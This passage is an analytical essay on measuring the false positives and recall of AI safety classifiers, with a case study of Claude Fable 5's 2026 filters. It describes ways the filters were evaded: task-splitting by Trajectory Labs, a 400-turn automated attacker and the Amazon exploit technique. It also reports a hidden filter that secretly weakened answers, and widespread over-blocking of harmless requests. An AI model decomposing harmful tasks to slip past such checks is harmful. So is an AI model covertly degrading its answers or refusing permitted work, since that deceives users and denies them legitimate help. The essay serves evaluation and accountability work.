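**Fallback.** Making false alarms cheaper lowers the threshold. Vickers and colleagues note that a threshold too low for a prostate biopsy might be reasonable for a skin biopsy, which is much less risky. A fallback to a weaker model does the same for a filter, because a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. Suppose that a block costs such a user 1 and a fallback costs 0.2, and that a full answer to a harmful request does 99 units of harm and the weaker model's answer does 9.9. The expected costs are:

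- full answer: p × 99
- fallback: p × 9.9 + (1 − p) × 0.2
- block: (1 − p) × 1

The full answer causes the least expected harm when p is below about 0.2%, the fallback when p is between 0.2% and 7.5%, and the block when p is above 7.5%. Without a fallback, the filter would block everything above 1%. The fallback therefore spares users a refusal when p is between 1% and 7.5%, but gives them a weaker answer when p is between 0.2% and 1%, where they would otherwise have received the full one.

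This means a fallback can reasonably have a much lower precision than a block. It also gives developers an incentive to flag more requests. How much better a fallback is than a block depends entirely on how well the weaker model serves the people affected. If it can't do their work at all, the fallback harms them as much as a block. An evaluator can estimate this harm by giving both models the same harmless flagged requests and comparing the answers. The weaker model also needs testing on harmful requests, since the 9.9 in the example is an assumption that could easily be too low.

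### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics can fairly question a figure like 99, because no experiment can measure how many blocked homework questions are as bad as one threat that reaches its target. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says that the ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. A precise formula can also make a guess look like a result, and a company can choose whichever weights make its filter look good.

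Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a test without a threshold. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 40% and no one knows whether that is high or low, the estimate can't guide a decision. Every working filter also has a threshold, which implies a range of weights even if nobody has discussed them. The argument shows that some weight is unavoidable, but it gives no reason to accept any particular one.

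The exact weight often doesn't matter. In the earlier example, 0.80 is the best of the three settings if a miss is anywhere from 36 to 699 times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who puts the ratio at 50 and someone who puts it at 500 would choose the same setting. For this reason, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting the results for a range of reasonable weights. If one filter is best across the whole range, there is no need to agree on a weight. Otherwise, the plot shows which disagreement needs settling. That disagreement may be about facts, such as how common harm is, instead of values. If harm were ten times rarer, the first person would choose 0.95 and the second would still choose 0.80.

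Expected cost can also be averaged over a range of thresholds, but the range has to be sensible. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), equals the expected cost averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 100%. In half of that range, a false alarm is treated as worse than a miss. If plausible thresholds for a safety filter run from 0.1% to 2%, the Brier score gives them less than 2% of the weight. Medical researchers had criticised the Brier score for including thresholds that no clinician would use, so Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over a chosen range. Evaluators still have to choose that range, and should do so before seeing the results.

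A developer can reduce the worry that its weights are self-serving by justifying them publicly. It can state the ratio in plain terms, such as "we accept up to 100 wrongly blocked requests to stop one harmful answer", and report whom it consulted and how the results change under other weights. People outside the company can then object to the number. Kramár and colleagues did much of this by publishing their weights, their reasons and the results under the earlier version. They changed the weights after seeing results, which is a weakness, but readers know about it only because they disclosed it.

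Some people object to adding up harms at all. They may think that no number of satisfied users makes up for helping with a mass murder, or that even a small group of users has a right to a working product. A developer can express these views as constraints, for example by requiring the filter to catch at least 95% of a set of test attacks, flag at most 0.1% of ordinary traffic and flag at most 2% of requests from any profession. Such limits are easy to check and don't require anyone to assign a value to a life.

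The limits are as subjective as the weights, however, and someone still has to explain why one is 95% and not 99%. They can also be impossible to meet together, in which case the developer has to decide which to relax, and so must again judge how much of one error is worth how much of the other. Sharp limits also make systems harder to compare, because a filter that flags 0.101% of traffic fails and one that flags 0.099% passes, although the difference may be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on false positives and dropped them because these jumps were confusing.

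A developer can combine the two approaches by ruling out any setting that breaks any of a few firm limits, then choosing the remaining setting with the lowest expected harm. The limits protect against outcomes that no reduction in other harms should excuse, and comparing expected harm settles the ordinary trade-offs. This works best with few limits, each loose enough that random variation in the measurements won't decide whether a filter passes.

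## Judging a developer's published figures in the case of Claude Fable 5

Outsiders can rarely label a sample of a company's live traffic, so they have to judge its filters mostly by the figures it publishes. Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic revised the model's filters several times in 2026 and published a figure with most revisions.

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. The main difference is the set of classifiers around Fable 5. At launch, these covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. A further filter, on AI development, was not visible to users.

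| Date in 2026 | What happened | Figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | filters trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make the hidden filter visible | none for the new version |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend access for everyone | none |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces a new cybersecurity classifier and the model's return | blocks one technique in over 99% of cases |
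| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology filter | about 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches | filters flag every harmful example in a cybersecurity test |

### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. This margin is the band of probably benign requests that the company blocks on purpose. Widening it makes the filter less likely to miss a harmful request that looks almost innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a trick that gets slightly past the filter may reach only the harmless requests in the margin.

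Anthropic argues that it had to accept this to release the model early. It says that misuse could be catastrophic, that attackers have strong reasons to look for gaps, and that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also points out that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal.

This is the previous section's argument that a miss can be much worse than a wrongful fallback, and it can justify a low precision. But it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. Suppose a wider margin adds 10,000 flags, of which 2 are on harmful requests. The wider margin is worth having only if a miss is at least about 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful fallback. Anthropic's post gives no figure for how many harmful requests the margin catches.

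The margin also makes false positives harder to define. In July, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. The filter should block the first two and allow the last. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. As in the earlier biology example, the filter's precision depends on whether blocks on low-risk requests count as correct.

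Anthropic hasn't defined false positives consistently. In August, it described very low-risk biology requests caught in the margin as false positives. In its September document on Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block requests in the margin, so on a literal reading they no longer count as false positives. It may not have meant to change the definition, but a claim of "fewer false positives" requires the same definition before and after.

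### Under 5% of sessions

The launch figure measures coverage, counted by session. Anthropic published it on release day and called it early data, so it presumably comes from staff and early customers, whose questions may differ from the public's.

Like any overall flag rate, the figure doesn't show the filter's precision or how unevenly flags are spread across topics. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the filter flagged all of them, along with 2% of all other sessions, the overall rate would still be only 4.9%.

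The people most likely to be affected soon complained. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the filter by using standard cancer terminology. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes the security researchers Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who wrote that the model refused even harmless tasks like reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche, who suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though the same question later worked normally.

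Like appeals, these reports show what kinds of mistake the filter made but can't give a rate.

A small test with no named author comes closer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes sending Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the general knowledge test:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
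| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's filters. The headline false positive rate of 36% is less informative, because it depends on the choice of subjects. A test of mathematics alone would have given 0%. The filter also blocked school biology more often than virology, which the test's author emphasizes, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

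None of the 15 computer security questions was blocked, which counts against Suiche's guess about keywords, at least for exam questions. With so few questions, though, the true rate could be as high as 18%. Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology requests at launch, so the biology blocks were correct under that policy, even though it is absurd to treat a question about giraffes and natural selection as a risk.

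### Fallback rates on benchmarks

Independent testers also encountered the filters. Most of the rates below come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The Terminal-Bench figure is for Fable 5.1 and comes from *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models.

| Benchmark | Share of tasks refused or sent to another model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
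| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5.1) | 8.6% (23 of 267) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | at least 37.6% |
| ProgramBench | 100% |

We calculate that Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The difference of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right.

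None of these is a false positive rate, because nobody labelled the tasks by whether Anthropic's policy covers them. As with ProgramBench, these rates don't contradict the launch figure, which is an average over ordinary sessions.

An average over benchmarks can also hide a large drop on one of them. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but moved the model from 2nd place to 94th on GPQA.

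How much a flag affects the user depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over, while developers who connect through the API get a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback. Even with a fallback, the drop in performance varies. For ProgramBench, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, gives scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, so a Fable 5 user would lose about five points. On Terminal-Bench, the published scores imply that 16 of the 23 tasks with a fallback (70%) succeeded, compared with 86% of the others, though the diverted tasks may have been harder.

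The results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, are slightly inconsistent. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. If Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of tasks, the overall pass rate would be about 21%, but the published rate is 22%, which implies that it took over on about 15%. The testers may have weighted the tasks or counted some refusals differently.

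### A filter that users could not see

The hidden filter covered requests about building advanced language models. According to Anthropic's original description, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, the safeguards would make Claude less effective at such work without telling the user or switching models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

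Together, the two numbers suggest a much heavier burden than either does alone. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the filter would weaken at least 30% of their requests. (Organisations that build language models probably send more than average, which would lower that share.)

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the practice appalling, and other critics worried that academics could no longer test the model fairly. Secrecy also removes most of the evidence an outsider could use, because testers can't count interventions they can't see. Even complaints stop being informative, since a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer will probably blame the model or their own prompt.

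Anthropic justified hiding the filter partly on grounds of precision. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can target requests more narrowly, with "very few false positives". This is plausible, since an attacker who never learns that the filter fired can't easily find its boundary, but no outsider could have checked the claim.

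The day after launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the filter visible, with a fallback to Opus 4.8. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. If so, the visible filter may be less precise than the hidden one, but people can at least measure it. The 0.03% estimate applied to the hidden filter.

### Over 99% of one technique

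Fable 5's launch figures for catching attacks depended on how the filters were tested. According to SC Media, the filters blocked 100% of offensive cybersecurity tasks when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that could back up and try again over 400 turns succeeded 5.4% of the time. The second figure is a better measure of how the filters perform against a determined attacker, although Anthropic notes that most of those tasks were simple.

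Three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response and said it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is recall on a single technique. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take about 300 attempts without a miss. It also provides little evidence of how well the classifier would block variations an attacker might try next.

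Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Its announcement is consistent with an increase of 0.1 percentage points, which would divert another 1,000 of every million harmless coding requests, or of 2 points, which would divert another 20,000. Programmers would hardly notice the smaller increase but might stop using the model over the larger one.

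Anthropic's own tests also make the benefit doubtful. Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Since flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, blocking the reported technique would prevent very little harm. The classifier probably benefited users by helping to get the model back, rather than by reducing cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the added limits as a response to the government's concerns, and the government lifted its controls on the day Anthropic announced the limits.

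### 85% fewer biology fallbacks

Anthropic's August figure comes from its own testing and compares the new biology filter with one that had diverted almost everything. A fall in fallbacks could mean fewer false alarms, lower recall or some of both. In this made-up example, the old filter flags 1,000 biology requests, including all 100 that the policy is meant to cover:

| | Old filter | New filter, high recall | New filter, low recall |
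|---|---|---|---|
| Covered requests flagged | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Other requests flagged | 900 | 52 | 110 |
| Total flagged | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Precision | 10% | 65% | 27% |
| Recall | 100% | 98% | 40% |

In both cases, fallbacks drop by 85% and precision rises, so only recall distinguishes them. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could mean 99% of that content or 80%.

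The 85% reduction means that for every 1,000 fallbacks under the old filter, 150 remain. If more than 150 of the original 1,000 were requests that the policy still covers, the new filter must miss some of them. So, assuming that Anthropic ran both filters on the same requests, either at most 15% of the old filter's biology flags were correct by the August policy, or the update lowered recall. The first explanation is quite believable, given how broad the launch filter was.

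The number of fallbacks also doesn't measure how much a fallback worsens the answer, which has changed. By August, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 for Fable 5 with fallbacks, so a person whose everyday health question is flagged by mistake now loses little.

Professional biologists gained much less from the update. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A toxicologist could have seen no improvement even though the average fell by 85%.

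### Fable 5.1 and later

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) comes closer to reporting both kinds of error. It defines recall as the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the filters flag, and Fable 5.1's filters flagged all of them. On defensive coding, such as patching known flaws, the filters blocked significantly less traffic than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic also stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so part of the drop in blocking comes from a narrower policy. It kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5.

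Anthropic's choice of test material limits what both results show. The perfect recall was measured on a fixed test set, so it is an upper estimate of recall against attackers who adapt. For the defensive coding test, the company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive. Users of Fable 5.1 may send different requests, and the filter may make the same mistakes as the language model that classified the sessions.

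One table in the same document gives an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 on benign requests through the API. Anthropic ran that test without the classifiers it uses in production, so the figure covers only refusals by the model itself and is the wrong one for judging the classifiers. It can be accurate even though the unsigned test found that Fable 5 blocked every high-school biology question.

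Outside testers found a gap that recall figures for single requests would not reveal. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known vulnerabilities. The filters blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into innocent-looking parts that the policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. The filters could have classified every request in those four sessions correctly under the policy. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, which would make the gap less serious.

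Complaints continued into November. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. It found one, then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer doesn't name the model, so this may not concern Fable. Anthropic's usage policy permits such work on one's own systems, but as Cornelißen points out, a filter can't determine who owns a project. Security professionals can apply for looser filters, but individuals have to show government identification, and Anthropic keeps their data. A full account of the burden on users would include these problems, which fallback rates don't measure.

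### What a complete report would contain

None of the announcements gives precision and recall for the same version of a filter on real traffic. OpenAI's definitions of the two for sensitive conversations, quoted near the start, would serve well here. Some details could help attackers, such as recall for each jailbreak technique, and a developer could reasonably show those only to outside auditors. The rest could be public:

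- **Coverage:** the share of requests, sessions and users affected, with dates, and with separate figures for the apps and the API.
- **Burden:** the same shares for the groups most affected, such as biologists and security staff.
- **Precision:** the result of labelling a random sample of flags, with the sample size, an interval and a count for each policy category, including the safety margin.
- **False positive rate:** separate figures for ordinary requests and hard negatives, with the production filters switched on.
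- **Recall:** results on a described set of harmful requests, with and without attempts at evasion, and an estimate of misses from unflagged traffic.
- **Changes:** the old and new filters compared on the same requests, under the same definitions, with both kinds of error.
- **Fallback quality:** how well the weaker model answers harmless flagged requests, and how much it helps with harmful ones.
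- **Hidden interventions:** whether any exist, and all of the above for each one.
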